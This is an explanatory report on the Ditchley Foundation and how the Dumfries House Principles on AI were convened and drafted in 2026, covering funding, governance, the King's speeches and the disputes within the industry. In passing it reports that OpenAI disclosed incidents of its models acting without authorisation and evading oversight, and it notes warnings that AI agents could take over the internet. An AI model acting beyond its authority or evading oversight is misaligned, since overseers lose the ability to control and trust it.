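# The Ditchley Foundation and the Dumfries House Principles on AI

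## What the Ditchley Foundation is and how it works

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence are ten voluntary principles for building and using AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on public policy, published them on 4 December 2026. They take their name from Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland where King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in September. No law or regulator enforces the principles, so readers have to judge them by who took part, who endorsed the text and how the organisers worked.

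On 17 September 2026 the King convened the meeting at Dumfries House to consider whether AI leaders could collectively champion a set of principles. Over the next eleven weeks Ditchley "facilitated" further confidential discussions, which in its usage means organising and steering them without being a party to them. On 4 December it published the text, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for people who had contributed. This sequence comes from the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), and two other accounts agree on the parts they cover. D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), on the Dumfries House website, credits the King with convening the meeting and Ditchley with publishing the result. The Associated Press report published by ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil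 principles* (2026), gives the same order of events, but its account of the confidential talks comes from Ditchley's statement and so doesn't independently confirm them.

### Purpose and house

Sir David Wills, a philanthropist, set up Ditchley in 1958 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe by bringing decision makers and experts together. Painful memories of the Second World War and fear of the Cold War motivated him, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Our Governance*. He also gave it a home at Ditchley Park, a Grade I listed mansion near Chipping Norton in Oxfordshire, which Winston Churchill had visited many times, according to the American Ditchley Foundation. The main part of the house has 23 bedrooms, and the house brings in some money when Ditchley is not using it. Netflix filmed *The Diplomat* there for six weeks in the summer of 2022.

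Ditchley is a company limited by guarantee and a registered charity. Its articles of association still give its purpose as education, in particular for the common benefit of British subjects and American citizens. In the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* (2024), the trustees describe a broader aim of sustaining "peace, freedom and order" by renewing democratic societies, states and their alliances. Affiliates in the United States (1964) and Canada (1981) recruit participants and pay for their travel, and a German branch opened in 2023.

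Ditchley brought AI into this programme largely because of geopolitics. In the same report, the trustees wrote that states would contest power in this century through fast-developing technologies, and they credited themselves with realising this earlier than most organisations. Ditchley therefore came to the 2026 talks with a long-standing interest in how democracies use AI and compete over it, which differs somewhat from the interests of a safety institute or a consumer group.

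### Who governs it and who pays

Ditchley's members, called governors, elect a Council of Management made up of trustees. The trustees are usually chosen from among the governors and serve four years, with the option of four more. The council appoints the director, who runs the charity day to day. Dame Karen Pierce has chaired the council since 1 January 2026. She was Britain's ambassador to the United States until February 2025 (Ditchley Foundation, 2025).

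James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, spoke for the foundation at the launch of the principles. He joined the British diplomatic service in 1990 and left in 2016, the year he became Ditchley's director-designate, according to a list of conference participants published online by the Institut Delors (2018), a Paris think tank. His last post there was director for data at the Foreign Office, responsible for adapting the ministry to the digital age. He studied English at Cambridge. An undated biography, Culture Summit's *James Arroyo*, also lists him as an adviser to the asset manager Pictet, an adviser on innovation in AI and data to the Brunswick Group, a communications consultancy, and a mentor to a few technology start-ups, some of them in language processing. The Ditchley Foundation's online profile, *James Arroyo OBE*, doesn't mention these roles, and it is unclear whether he still holds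 them.

Ditchley used to pay for part of its spending from capital. In the year to March 2022 it took in £1.3 million, including £1.04 million from donations and legacies, and spent £3.1 million, according to *The Ditchley Foundation*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register. It covered most of the gap from its investments. A year later the trustees were planning to draw about 9% of the portfolio annually, and they admitted in the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2022-2023* (2023) that this rate was unsustainable.

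A bequest from Catherine Wills, the founder's daughter, rescued them. She died in 2022 and left Ditchley an estate worth close to £75 million, including an Oxfordshire farm, a Scottish estate with fishing on the Spey, an investment portfolio and some racehorses. Total funds rose from £25 million in March 2023 to £99 million a year later. By March 2025 Ditchley had assets of £102 million, annual spending of £4.6 million and 60 employees, according to OpenCharities' *The Ditchley Foundation*, a copy of the register entry.

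Donations in 2023-24 came to £1.05 million, a little under a quarter of spending. Ditchley describes itself as independent of the interests of any government, political party or company. The endowment makes this fairly credible financially, because no single donor could force Ditchley to close by withdrawing support.

The accounts do list some donors with ties to AI. Microsoft gave in both 2022-23 and 2023-24. The 2022-23 list also includes Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI start-ups, and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt once ran Google. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Amazon are on neither list, though each list has an anonymous entry. Ditchley publishes the names without amounts, so the size of Microsoft's gifts is unknown. The lists also don't show who paid for the talks of autumn 2026, which fall in the financial year ending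 in March 2027. Ditchley did not mention the talks' funding in its launch statement.

No executive of an AI company is on record as a trustee of the Ditchley Foundation. Members of its Council of Management include a BBC diplomatic correspondent, an adviser at Banco Santander and the chief executive of a clean-energy company. The foundation's annual reports name only trustees, senior staff and committee members, so they can't be used to check the wider body of governors.

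Ditchley's closest tie to the AI industry is its Programme Committee, an advisory group that meets three times a year. Members help Ditchley choose conference chairs and find people to invite. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Programme Committee*, they include Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, and Owen Larter, who leads policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind. Larter also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI laboratories, and spent 11 years at Microsoft before joining DeepMind, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Owen Larter*.

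Both Google DeepMind and Microsoft had people among the contributors to the principles. One company whose conduct the principles address had given Ditchley money, and another employs a member of the committee that helps with its invitations. Such ties are to be expected in a charity that works by bringing influential people together, and there is no evidence that either company got anything in return. Ditchley did not mention the committee in its account of the 2026 talks, but the ties are still a good reason to ask who drew up the guest list.

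### How a discussion runs

Ditchley holds about ten conferences and around a hundred smaller sessions a year, all by invitation only. The smallest are what the Ditchley Foundation's *Our mission* calls "small backchannel talks with key people".

A conference on AI in early 2025 is a good example of the full-length version. The programme, the Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), runs from Thursday lunch to Saturday breakfast. On the first afternoon the director introduced speakers on the current state of AI, then on threats and opportunities for national security, and then on building resilient AI capabilities. Participants who wanted to speak after them raised a nameplate. On Friday morning the participants split into three working groups, one on AI capabilities and infrastructure, one on defence, arms control and ethics, and one on the resilience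 of society. Each group had a chair and a rapporteur (a note-taker who reports back), who gave the whole conference the main points as they saw them. Other members of the group could then add to the account. A rapporteur for the whole conference then went over the conclusions and the remaining disagreements. In the evening Ditchley briefed a wider invited audience over Zoom, and there was a black-tie dinner.

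Everything said at such an event falls under the Ditchley Rule. In the wording of the 2025 programme, "all contributions are unattributable and interventions are made in strict confidence". Participants are "free to draw afterwards on the substances of what has been said", but may never tell an outsider who said it. The rule also covers conversations outside the formal sessions and any note Ditchley later writes. Nobody records the discussion. People attend in a personal capacity and speak for no country or institution.

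The rule protects speakers' identities but leaves participants fairly free to use what they hear. An executive who hears a good argument over dinner may use it at work, or even publish it, as long as they don't reveal who made it. Someone from an AI company can therefore admit to a worry or suggest a concession without committing their employer to it. But outsiders cannot find out afterwards which company argued for a sentence and which wanted it removed. Ditchley called the 2026 talks confidential in its launch statement but did not say whether the Ditchley Rule applied to them.

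A short written report follows each conference. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Past Events*, these reports are the director's personal reflections and do not commit any participant to their contents. Each report lists those present but attributes no comments to anyone. This suits a conversation because nobody has to negotiate the wording. It would not work well for a text like the principles, whose wording matters a great deal and which companies are meant to stand behind, so Ditchley had to go beyond its normal routine.

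### AI work before September 2026

Ditchley said at the launch that AI had been a sustained area of its work for a decade. That would date the start of this work to 2016, the year Arroyo was appointed. The annual reports for 2022 to 2024 adequately support the more recent part of the claim.

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Ditchley held a conference on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots like it. The trustees wrote that the conference gathered many of the leading companies in the field. That April, Ditchley worked with the US National Security Council on a meeting about controls on investment in Chinese technology. In January 2024 it ran a conference on how democratic states could best use AI, and in February another on AI in work and education. In *Global Implications of the EU's AI Act*, it also partnered with the Institute of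 AI on two events about the law. Perhaps the closest precedent for its work in 2026 was a September 2023 discussion of transatlantic principles for police access to data, though that subject was far narrower.

At the launch, Ditchley singled out a meeting held in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first summit of its kind. Ditchley described the meeting as a "pre-discussion" that it had convened in partnership with Berkeley, with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers. The meeting, held at Ditchley Park, was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together scientists from China and the West.

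Ditchley had a smaller part in it than the word "convened" suggests. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) names four scientists as the conveners: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center is Russell's research group, which Ditchley's account calls "Berkeley". According to FAR.AI staff (2023), in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI "organized and facilitated" the event, with the Berkeley center and Ditchley as partners. On this evidence, Ditchley was a partner and supplied the house, while others chose the purpose and ran the discussion.

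The meeting also produced a signed joint statement, which Ditchley conferences normally do not. Four of the nineteen signatories were from Chinese institutions. They wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability and submit the most advanced ones to independent audits. They also wanted clear red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, and called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories were mostly academics and policy researchers, and none signed as an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Strong demands are easier to agree on when the companies that would have to meet them are absent, but in 2026 those companies took part.

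This record qualified Ditchley to bring competitors, officials and academics into one private conversation and to keep their confidences. It had the staff and the house, enough money not to depend on any one participant, and a director used to diplomacy. It had also dealt with several of the relevant companies before. It had much less practice at negotiating a common text among companies with a commercial stake in the wording. The 2023 statement is weak evidence of that skill, because FAR.AI ran the meeting and scientists signed the result. Ditchley's annual reports for 2022 to 2024 also give no sign that it has ever tested or audited an AI system, and as a charity it has no power to make a company keep a promise.

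## What King Charles did, and the link with Dumfries House

Ditchley ran the talks, but the King convened the September meeting and hosted the December reception, and he gave a speech at each.

No published account shows King Charles writing any of the ten principles. The King's Foundation, his own charity, credits him only with convening, and it would have had every reason to mention it if he had written part of the text. Reuters describes guidelines developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, although The Straits Times' headline for the Reuters report, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), could give the impression that he wrote some of them. Because the later talks were confidential, outsiders can't rule out that he or his staff commented on a draft.

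### His earlier interest in AI

In December the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, called the effort to make AI a force for good "a new crusade for the king", though it was at least three years old by then. In November 2023 King Charles recorded a video message for the opening session of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to *King warns of 'A.I. risk' at Bletchley summit* (Elston, 2023), he ranked AI among the greatest technological leaps in human history, but he also spoke of "significant risks" and said the technology might advance faster than people could understand it.

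The King later raised the matter in person with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips. Huang was at St James's Palace to receive the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. In the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*, Huang recalled that the King said there was something he wanted to talk about and handed him a letter, which was a copy of the 2023 speech. "He obviously cares very deeply about AI safety," Huang said. Huang therefore already knew the King's views when he came to Ayrshire as his guest in September 2026.

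### What the palace promised and what he said

Royal officials presented the King as a listener. Politico reported the plan for a private gathering of about 30 senior AI figures before it was announced. A royal official told Politico that the King could, as sovereign, "convene top level stakeholders". The official added that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". This account comes from *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026), a summary of Politico's story published on 8 September.

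An unnamed royal source then gave the Sunday Times a similar account, which The News International repeated in *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026). According to this source, the King hoped to provide "a neutral space" and wanted to ask whether a set of principles would be helpful. He thought the task was difficult but worth attempting. The evidence is anonymous and second-hand, but it fits the purpose that Ditchley later gave for the meeting. If this account is right, the King arrived at Dumfries House with the idea of common principles already in mind. By asking his guests whether principles would help, he would have partly set the agenda, even if he left the answer to them.

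The King did give his views on the day, and Buckingham Palace shared parts of the speech with the press before he delivered it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology*. One of the longer extracts appears in O'Sullivan (2026), in *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence*. The King told the executives that he found the substance and pace of AI development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He credited AI with saving lives through medicine and the life sciences, but said its creators were increasingly warning that it might develop "darker capacities – perhaps even to take life". He saw some urgency in considering "the existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", and asked whether the world did not need "sufficient means of control" before it was too late.

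In debates about AI, an existential danger usually means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. People who worry about such dangers tend to fear that someone might use a powerful system to do enormous harm, or that a system might escape human control. The King's sentence about existential dangers covers only misuse. His remark about darker capacities is closer to loss of control, as is his statement to the executives that people who care about the moral side of humanity were "anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny".

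The headline of Stan (2026), *We will not lose control of our destiny*, is part of that line and looks like a promise from the King. In the speech, it was something other people wanted to hear from the companies. According to Stan's summary, nobody made any commitments at the meeting.

In the rest of the speech, the King asked the executives to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI and how to gain its benefits "with safety at its heart", according to the Associated Press report *The king and AI* (ABC News, 2026). He also asked how they might build international cooperation and consensus. He told them their job was to keep the technology "firmly in the service of humanity, community and the natural world".

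The mention of the natural world reflects an idea he calls harmony. He holds that people "are a part of nature, not apart from it", and that modern society should therefore live in balance with the natural world. He told the meeting that harmony was relevant to AI because innovation has to be considered within the wider systems everyone depends on. The published extracts include no test for deciding when an AI product fails to meet this standard. A natural reading is that the technology should be judged not only on what it can do but also on effects such as the electricity and water a data centre uses, or what a new system does to a town's jobs.

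Taken literally, the official's assurance that the King would keep his views to himself was wrong, since "deeply concerning" is a view. It was more accurate about how he handled the dispute then dividing the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had recently written that companies might need to slow their work down, and Huang had criticised the idea. ABC News noted that the King named no company or country, and in the published extracts he neither supports nor opposes a slowdown. He called for means of control without specifying whether governments, companies or an international body should hold them.

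### The December speech

Eleven weeks later, at Buckingham Palace, the King spoke more firmly, and this time about a written text. He said the question of responsible AI had become "even more acute" since September. He said the principles rested on an understanding that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces" and could develop in harmony. This was a slightly broader use of "harmony" than in September, when he had applied it to the relation between people and nature. He also placed responsibility on people rather than machines. According to The Straits Times, he said the decisions, their consequences and the future would remain "ours".

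The King then said he hoped that the relationships formed during the work would last and bring about "the more rapid and practical implementation of these principles". He wanted this because "clearly we have little time to lose" in securing the safety of humanity and its opportunities "in harmony with nature", ABC News reported.

In September the King had asked what principles should guide AI. Now he wanted a particular set of them put into practice quickly, which is hard to read as anything but support for the text. He left open how this should be done, and Ditchley had described the principles as not intended to prescribe a system of regulation. That gave him some protection, because it is safer for a king to ask companies to carry out a voluntary promise than to ask Parliament for a law.

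### The constitutional limit

The British monarch acts on the advice of ministers, who answer to Parliament, and by convention stays out of party politics. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist whose account of the constitution is still influential, thought the sovereign kept three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He had in mind private conversations with ministers, so his formula doesn't really cover Charles's warning to company executives, extracts of which were given to the press.

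In his more ordinary speeches, he usually handles the limit by keeping to the government's positions and giving extra weight to subjects he cares about. On 17 September 2025, a year to the day before the meeting in Scotland, he addressed President Trump at Windsor Castle. In *The King's speech at the US State Banquet* (2025) he praised a trade deal, a submarine partnership with the United States and Australia, support for Ukraine and new agreements on technology, all of which were government policy. He also spoke about restoring nature for later generations, which he presented as an ambition the two countries shared.

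The AI speeches are close to this pattern. Kanishka Narayan, the government's AI minister, attended the September meeting. Four days before the December reception, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and could do significant harm if developers and governments did not act quickly. Burnham also wanted to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to reach a global agreement on AI. The King's talk of having little time to lose was no stronger than Burnham's warning. It is not publicly known whether ministers saw either speech in advance.

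There is still a reasonable objection to what the King did. How fast companies should build AI, and who should control it, are political questions even when the main parties do not disagree about them. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and a hereditary monarch who speaks of existential dangers lends weight to one side. Voters cannot remove him if they think he is mistaken. Neither the Associated Press report of September nor the Reuters report of December quotes anyone making this objection, although the Associated Press noted that his comments on social issues can be influential.

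The objection seems fairly weak as things stood in 2026, because the King and the government were giving similar warnings and he avoided recommending a particular remedy. It would become much stronger if a later government decided against new limits on AI and he kept pressing for the principles in public.

### Why the companies came

Andrew Rogoyski, director of innovation and partnerships at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, gave the Associated Press two reasons why the King could bring such people together. The first was that there is "a certain sort of cachet to coming to Buckingham Palace". The second was Britain's position. Britain was a pioneer of AI and has a voice in international discussions, but it is not one of the two countries leading the technology, and Rogoyski saw an independence of spirit in that.

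The first reason is easy to believe, though it explains the December reception better than the journey to Ayrshire. The second needs some qualification. British neutrality between the United States and China should help most when companies from both attend, but all four AI businesses that the press named in September were American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. Neutrality may have made the event more comfortable for them, but on this evidence it did not bring American and Chinese companies together.

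Britain also had some standing in AI. The Associated Press pointed to the country's AI Security Institute, a well-regarded government research body, and to the many AI researchers Britain produces, including Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The King's personal approach to Huang may also have helped.

Attending was also easy for companies, because the meeting was private, had no public agenda, and did not require them to agree to anything. An invitation from the King probably did a good deal to persuade senior people to attend. It gives much less reason to think that they would accept a demanding obligation once there, and he had no power to impose one.

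### The house and the charity

The architect brothers John and Robert Adam designed Dumfries House in the 1750s for the fifth Earl of Dumfries, and Thomas Chippendale supplied much of its furniture. The house stands near Cumnock in East Ayrshire, a former coal-mining area. In 2007 its owner, the Marquess of Bute, put the house and its contents up for sale. Charles, then Prince of Wales, led a consortium that bought them for £45 million, of which his charitable foundation borrowed £20 million. The purchase kept the collection together in the house, which opened to the public the following year.

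Dumfries House is the headquarters of the King's Foundation, a charity, though press reports often call it the King's residence or his estate. Charles is the foundation's Royal Founding President and, according to Stan, founded it in 1990. The foundation uses the estate for education and community events. The estate has a health and wellbeing centre, and the foundation's local attractions also include an outdoor swimming pool and a town hall in nearby New Cumnock. Visitors can take a tour, stay at the lodge or hire the house for a wedding or a corporate event.

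Dumfries House also regularly hosts summits and round tables, mostly on nature and sustainability, D'Cruz said in the foundation's statement on the principles. Hosting a meeting of AI executives was therefore normal for the house, though the subject was slightly unusual.

The King's charities helped run the September event as well as providing the venue. Stanciuc listed four organisers: Ditchley, the King's Foundation, the King's Trust and the Sustainable Markets Initiative. The last three are the King's own organisations. He set up the King's Trust, a youth charity, in the 1970s and launched the Sustainable Markets Initiative, a business network, in 2020. Most other reports mention only Ditchley, and there is no public account of how the four divided the work. The King's organisations, as well as Ditchley's committee, could therefore have supplied names for the guest list.

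### How the estate is connected with the principles

The principles are named after Dumfries House because the first meeting took place there. Texts of this kind often take the name of the place where people met, as with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the 2023 summit. Ditchley published the document on the day of the reception in London. The name doesn't make the estate an author, and neither the house nor the King's Foundation has any stated role in enforcing the principles.

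The foundation's statement is consistent with this. In it, the foundation welcomed the publication and thanked everyone who had attended the summit and contributed to the principles. D'Cruz described the principles as building on the September discussions, and did not claim that the foundation had helped draft them.

The King's concept of harmony, for which he describes Dumfries House as a base, may also have influenced the principles. According to them, AI must serve the environment as well as humanity, which is close to what he asked of the executives in September. On its own, this is weak evidence of his influence. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, so a group of companies, officials and academics might well have included the environment without his prompting.

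In the foundation's statement, D'Cruz wrote that the principles recognise the importance of drawing on "the wisdom of the natural world", and on knowledge that already exists across communities and cultures. AI companies seldom write like that about their products, but the King has talked about nature in this way for decades. The most likely explanation is that his speech, or people who share his outlook, shaped this part of the text.

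## From the September meeting to an agreed text

Politico reported on the Dumfries House gathering nine days before it took place, citing two anonymous people who knew the plans. One of them named three guests: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Politico approached all three, according to Stan. Benanti declined to comment, Nvidia did not reply, and DeepMind would not discuss Hassabis's movements.

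### Who came

The anonymous source was right about the two executives. A photograph in ABC News shows the King walking to the meeting with Huang and Hassabis. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, also attended. Buckingham Palace expected someone from Anthropic, and O'Sullivan reported that day that Anthropic had sent people, without naming them. He also mentioned "the Pope's advisor", who was almost certainly Benanti.

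The meeting took place on a single day, Thursday 17 September 2026. O'Sullivan's report, published that afternoon, refers to a summit "today", the Associated Press reported that the King addressed the executives on Thursday, and the Ditchley Foundation dates its group photograph to the same day. None of them mentions a second day, so descriptions of a two-day summit are probably mistaken.

The figure of about 30 guests comes from the plans, and neither the Associated Press nor O'Sullivan gave a head count afterwards. If that figure is roughly right, press reports identify only about a sixth of the guests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is the only member of a government among those identified. D'Cruz wrote that civil society was represented alongside technology companies and government, but gave no names.

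None of these September reports mentions an academic, so it is harder to establish whether any came. In December Ditchley said the palace reception brought together people who had contributed to the principles, including participants from six named companies, "as well as leading voices from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy". That could mean the academics helped to develop the text, or only that they attended the reception. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, took it the first way. The companies' involvement is therefore much better documented than anyone else's.

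The September reports do not mention Microsoft or Amazon, two of the six companies. Either they sent people whom reporters did not notice, or they joined during the autumn. The Associated Press and O'Sullivan also name nobody from Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. Some of these may be among the "other major technology companies" that Ditchley mentioned in December without naming.

Reporters did not name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, among the guests, though both had just argued publicly for slowing down. Huang, who disagreed with them, attended and gave a speech. Friar and the Anthropic representatives could have argued for restraint, but a finance chief has less freedom than a chief executive to commit a company to something new. This may be one reason the work continued after the meeting.

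### An industry arguing about speed

The argument had started earlier in the month, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Coxon warned people not to underestimate AI and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with human life. Amodei responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay saying that the industry might have to slow down, and that AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) could take over the internet unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Altman then wrote on social media that AI progress "could go very badly" and that slowing it was "well worth the cost", the Associated Press reported. The day before the meeting, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, in some cases acting without authorisation or evading oversight.

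Huang spoke straight after the King. He said that when a product is not safe enough, its maker should "hold it back and keep engineering", and that companies had always done this. He wanted each company to take responsibility for developing its technology safely and testing it before release.

Huang and Amodei both want companies to be careful, but they disagree about who has to act. Huang thinks a company can do its duty alone, by testing what it sells. Amodei was worried about the pace of the whole field, which one company's restraint does little to slow if its rivals carry on, so he proposed, among other things, a coordinated plan for a slowdown involving countries as well as companies. Principles that both men could support had to cover their common ground without deciding between them.

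In the same month, major AI developers also agreed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a set of safety commitments, with the Trump administration, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A company that had just accepted duties from its own government had less reason to accept a second set of specific duties in Scotland, though it might well welcome a broader statement of values.

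Campaigners in Ayrshire had a more local complaint, the scale of proposed developments in Scotland, presumably data centres. On Tuesday 15 September they wrote "AI? Eh naw" (roughly, "AI? Er, no") in huge letters on Prestwick beach, under the flight path into the airport, where arriving delegates might see it. The protest's coordinator, Lisa Beacham, praised the King's record as an environmentalist and hoped he would tell the technology leaders that campaigners saw a serious environmental threat. Another campaigner, Roz Lauchlin, wanted a moratorium until people knew what the plans would mean for Scotland. These details come from Geo News' *King Charles faces bold AI backlash* (2026). There is no report that either woman, or anyone else from the campaign, was inside the house on 17 September.

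### The question put to the guests

According to Ditchley, the guests met to consider whether a set of principles could be "collectively championed" so that AI would serve human dignity and benefit societies. Before the meeting, the palace had said, a little more loosely, that the aim was to "advance thinking" on principles that industry leaders, experts and wider society could champion.

Championing a principle means supporting it in public. This is a weaker commitment than promising to follow it, and much weaker than letting someone else check compliance. The word "champion" therefore made it easier for guests to agree.

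Agreeing a text was harder because everyone had to support it collectively. A sentence about slowing down could go no further than the most reluctant company would defend in public. So if the organisers needed every large company on board, that company had something close to a veto over each sentence.

However, a company that restrains itself is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, so it may accept limits in a joint text that it would never offer alone. Amodei's call for coordination depends on this reasoning. Asking companies together can therefore produce a stronger answer than asking them separately, provided they expect each other to act on the result, which is hard to achieve with a voluntary text.

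In the known programme for the day, the King gave opening remarks, Huang spoke next, and Ditchley then facilitated private discussions among the guests. Reporters could quote from both speeches, but neither the Associated Press nor O'Sullivan reported anything a guest said in the discussions.

O'Sullivan's story was online before five o'clock on the afternoon of the first meeting. It already described a "framework" meant to present AI as more than a driver of capability and efficiency, and as something that upholds human dignity and supports the flourishing of people and the planet. Dignity and the environment both appear in the principles that Ditchley published in December. Since a reporter could describe this outlook so early, the organisers had probably settled on it before the meeting. The autumn talks would then have tested it and filled in the detail.

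Nobody made a commitment at the meeting, but the guests must have agreed at least provisionally. Ditchley later called it "the meeting which launched this work".

### Seventy-eight days

The project went from a question to ten principles, with notes on their practical implications, in the 78 days between 17 September and 4 December. Ditchley covers the whole period in one sentence of its launch statement, saying that the principles "evolved through further confidential discussions" that it facilitated. The statement gives no dates, places or number of sessions for these discussions.

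LaCasse wrote on the day of publication that negotiations had begun two months earlier. This was probably rounded, because the same sentence ties the start to the King's invitation. Exactly two months would put the start of serious work in early October, leaving Ditchley about two weeks after the meeting to prepare a draft.

The end date itself probably affected the negotiations. The King was to host a reception at Buckingham Palace, which the prime minister and the head of Google DeepMind attended. Such an event is awkward to postpone, so once people knew the date, everyone involved had a reason to settle. Anyone still unhappy with a sentence also had more power to get it changed, since the organisers could hardly present a text that a leading company had just disowned. It isn't public when the palace chose the date, so the size of this effect is a guess.

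Seventy-eight days is fast for a text that needed support from several competing companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Its organisers consulted nearly a thousand participants and published three drafts before the final version. The comparison somewhat overstates Ditchley's speed, because the European code is far longer and helps companies show that they comply with a law, and companies argue harder over wording that a regulator will apply to them.

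### Who held the pen

Accounts of Ditchley's part in the writing differ. The table sets them side by side.

| Account | What Ditchley did | What the companies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Foundation | "facilitated" confidential discussions | contributed to the development of the principles |
| The Straits Times, carrying Reuters | "helped facilitate the discussions" | had the guidelines "developed with" them |
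| Constantin | "developed the text in confidential talks with participants" | took part in those talks |
| LaCasse | "drafted the framework" | negotiated and agreed to it |
| ABC News, carrying the Associated Press | published the guidelines | were "on hand" for the publication |

Ditchley says the text "evolved" and names no author. LaCasse describes Ditchley as the drafter and the companies as parties to a negotiation, a more definite account than anyone else gives.

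The press reports are weak evidence against Ditchley's account. Both Constantin and LaCasse link to Ditchley's launch statement, and neither cites anyone who was in the talks. LaCasse makes the claim about drafting when mentioning that statement, but Ditchley never says in it that it drafted anything. Most likely, both reporters read "facilitated" and put it into plainer words. If so, their versions are interpretations of one source and can't settle what happened.

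Still, their interpretation is probably close to the truth. A group of thirty can't easily write a page together, so somebody has to produce a draft, collect comments and decide what goes into the next version. Among competitors, that job usually falls to whoever has no stake in the outcome. Roger Fisher and William Ury call this kind of method the one-text procedure in their negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes*. Their best-known example is the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. American officials wrote a draft, asked each side what was wrong with it without asking either to accept it, revised it, and repeated the process. They produced about 23 drafts in thirteen days.

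No participant has publicly described how the principles were drafted. Ditchley's staff may have written the text while the companies shaped it by objecting, much as the Americans drafted at Camp David while Egypt and Israel decided what they could accept. This would reconcile most of the accounts of 2026, since Ditchley could have written every sentence and still have called its role facilitation. Its director, James Arroyo, is a former diplomat and would have known how such drafting works. But it is equally possible that a company or an academic supplied the first draft.

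For a reader judging the text, who could remove a sentence matters more than who wrote it. Ditchley has not said in its launch statement whether every participant saw each draft, whether the large companies saw it before the others, or whether anyone had to approve the final version. It is also unclear what happened to comments from people outside industry. The organisers could have published over a theologian's objections much more easily than over Nvidia's, even if both commented.

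### What they disagreed about

The only public evidence of conflict comes from the King's speech at the December reception. He thanked the participants for their engagement and said that there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". LaCasse reported that the King also praised "a remarkable willingness to listen", which he said might not sound particularly revolutionary but seemed to him rather important.

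He did not say what the disagreements were about, who was on which side or how they ended. A host thanking his guests has good reason to play down their arguments, so his mentioning disagreement at all suggests there was a fair amount of it. He may have known about it only from what Ditchley told him.

The pace of development is the most likely point of dispute, given what Amodei, Altman and Huang had said in September. The published text describes prudence at the frontier as common sense. Amodei can read that as support for going more slowly, and Huang can read it as a description of what careful engineers already do. The wording may have come out of a hard argument, or the drafter may have foreseen the argument and worded the first draft to avoid it.

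A second candidate is what AI should ultimately become. Ditchley said at the launch that the principles could not resolve every philosophical question, "such as AI's ultimate form", or what it would mean for people no longer to be the only source of advanced intelligence. Organisers seldom list a question as open unless somebody raised it. Hassabis said in December that AI should be a tool for science and human progress and not "an unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". If the other participants had all agreed with him, Ditchley would have had less reason to call the matter unresolved. But documents of this kind often include such caveats about deep questions, so this is only weak evidence of disagreement.

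### The case for and against drafting in private

An executive who proposes a strict rule in public appears to admit that their own products are dangerous, and journalists, regulators and opposing lawyers will quote the remark. If the executive later accepts something weaker, the same people will report a retreat. In private, the executive can try out an idea and drop it. This was a considerable advantage for competitors who had been contradicting each other in the newspapers that week. Getting Huang and senior people from Anthropic to look for common wording would have been much harder in front of cameras.

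Working in private also saved time, because Ditchley did not have to publish drafts, wait for comments or answer them. It finished before Britain's G20 presidency began. A text in December was more useful to a government seeking a global agreement than a better one would have been the following summer.

The public can't see how the wording changed. The sentence about prudence, for example, may have begun as a promise to pause under certain conditions, which one company then weakened until only common sense was left. Or it may have been absent at first, and a determined minority got it into a text that most of the companies would have preferred without it. The sentence could therefore mark how far the industry retreated or how far it advanced, and because the published words are the same in both cases, a reader can't tell whether to expect more from these companies or less.

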